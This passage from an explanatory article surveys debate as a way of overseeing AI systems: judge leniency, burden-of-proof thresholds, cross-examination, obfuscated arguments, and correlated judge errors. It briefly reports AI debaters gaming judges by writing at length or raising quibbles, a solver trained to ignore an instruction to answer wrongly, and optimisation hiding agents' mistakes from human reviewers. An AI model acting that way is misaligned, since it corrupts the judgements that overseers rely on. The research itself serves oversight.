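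| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 16.0 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 7.5 |

Most of the judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues tested each pairing in four formats, and wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the errors in 14 of the 20 cases. These percentages understate the judges' leniency because most of the answers were right, which left fewer wrong ones to accept. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, got only about 26% of the problems wrong. Its judge accepted roughly six in ten of those wrong answers after consultancy and a third after debate, but rejected only about one in twenty of the right ones.

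Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often failed to check. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking in 82% of those after consultancy but only 31% of those after debate. An AI model made these assessments, and no person checked them. In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

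Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver helped a weakened judge, but they were training the debaters, so the solver could learn to use its reply better.

### Where to put the burden of proof

If judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, a rubric should make them reject an answer unless they have good reason to think it correct. Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that its flawed reasoning was fine, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. If a wrong acceptance does c times as much harm as a wrong rejection, the judge should accept only when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds c/(c + 1). This threshold is 50% when the two errors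 do equal harm and 75% when c = 3.

A high threshold lets a critic win by raising vague doubts. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to quibble about whether a question was about real or complex numbers, though this seldom won it a majority of the judge's eight verdicts. The rubric should also require the critic to name a specific error and explain how it changes the answer. Ben named an error but didn't show that the number of handshakes was anything other than 21. A judge who held him to this standard would have to count the handshakes before voting for him.

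Nobody has tested this division of the burden directly. In their original instructions for programming problems, Elasky and colleagues partly reversed it by telling the judge to reject a program only if the judge could find an input that made it fail, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. They also told the judge to trace an example through the program and to treat the solver's defence as biased.

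Removing all four instructions had mixed effects. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy but barely changed in debate (0.833 to 0.847), which roughly halved the benefit of debate to 7.3 points. With the gpt-oss judge, macro-F1 in debate fell from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because the judge returned more verdicts that the software couldn't read. The researchers removed the instructions together, so the effect of each one is unknown. They suspect that requiring a failing input had encouraged the Qwen judge to invent bugs in correct programs.

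Correct answers can also rest on bad reasoning. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic approve a solution with the right final number without checking the step the solution depended on. A developer who rewarded such solutions might train a model that reasons badly but happens to be right on the training questions. To prevent this, the judge would have to decide whether the argument supports the answer, and Ana would lose by that standard.

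### Ambiguous words and tangled arguments

Some ways of misleading a judge are easier to prevent with rules for the debaters. Without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate, so they set a limit and reduced the critic's reward when it went over. An instruction alone would probably have had less effect. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, training with the usual reward taught it to ignore that instruction and solve the problems.

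Trials with human debaters revealed other problems before AI models could argue well enough to take part. In late 2019 a team at OpenAI looked for ways for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes that work, and *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, continues it. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language, for example by using a word in one sense to defend one claim and in another sense to defend the next. Each claim sounds reasonable by itself, and an honest opponent can't ask for a definition of every word in advance.

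Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent and quote the answer. The earlier copy hasn't seen how the argument developed, so it can't tell which definition will be convenient later. If its answer contradicts what the opponent now says, the judge can see that the opponent has changed the meaning.

This is practical with AI systems because developers can save a copy of a model and return to it. Nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind, so experiments with human debaters can only approximate the procedure. UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments, including Michael and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, did not use cross-examination. It has invited researchers to test whether the benefit of cross-examination can be reproduced.

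Cross-examination did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are long, complicated arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't point to the step that fails. Changing the burden of proof doesn't solve this either. If judges accept long arguments in which no one can find a mistake, they will sometimes accept false answers, but if they reject all such arguments, they will also reject true answers that need long proofs.

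Theorists have proposed a format called prover–estimator debate that avoids the problem under certain conditions. UK AISI noted that no one had tested it with people, and that protocols of this kind rely on small changes in the inputs not changing the results much. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the format's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker form of equilibrium than earlier work used. The paper presents a new protocol that has worst-case guarantees and gives honest debaters a strategy that is best whatever their opponents do.

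### Judges who share a bias

All these rules assume that judges usually decide correctly once they have the relevant facts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, and nothing the debaters clarify will help if all the judges share a blind spot.

The protocol in Geoffrey Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from May 2025, compensates for such errors by letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite some of the judge's answers. The attacker chooses a set R of questions to rewrite, provided that

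Pr(x is in R) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution over questions and ε is the largest share that the judge is assumed to get wrong. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, the attacker can change up to ten answers. That is enough to defeat a claim that depends on a chain of three answers, since changing one breaks the chain, but not a claim with 30 separate answers in its favour, any one of which would be sufficient. If the debaters have unlimited ability, the defender wins exactly when the argument would survive every permitted set of changes.

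The protocol assumes that judges err on at most a share ε of the questions in μ. If μ describes the questions people normally answer, debaters can steer towards the ones that judges get wrong. Developers could instead record the questions that trained debaters ask and measure judges' errors on those. But they would still have to assume that judges answer nearly all of them correctly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates AI agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

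The protocol may also reject true claims. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai considered a claim about whether a particular computer program ever stops running. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions are relevant to that program, so the attacker could rewrite every answer about it and win even if the claim is true.

Irving's protocol doesn't change the judges, but an organiser could also choose judges whose biases differ. This is one possible response to biased judgement, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list in *AI alignment is a human problem* as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. The theory goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each juror independently has a chance p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.7 that is 78%, and the probability approaches 100% as the jury grows.

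A shared bias can make jurors more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Suppose that on one such question, jurors from one background are right 30% of the time and jurors from another are right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three jurors from the first group is right 22% of the time. Replacing one of them with a juror from the second group raises this to 43%, and replacing two raises it to 74%. A diverse jury therefore helps reliably only if the jurors without the bias are numerous or accurate enough to outvote the others.

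Three jurors from the second group would do even better, at 90%, but the organiser may not know which group has the bias. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) discusses a theorem that diverse groups generally outperform more competent groups of similar size, and notes that critics have questioned the theorem's mathematical rigour. The example here, with only a few jurors, shows that the result can't hold for every vote.

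Jurors' errors also have to be fairly independent. If any two jurors' errors have correlation ρ, then n votes are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates ρ at 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated votes by Qwen3 models on one test. At ρ = 0.95, nine votes are worth about 1.05 independent votes. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes.
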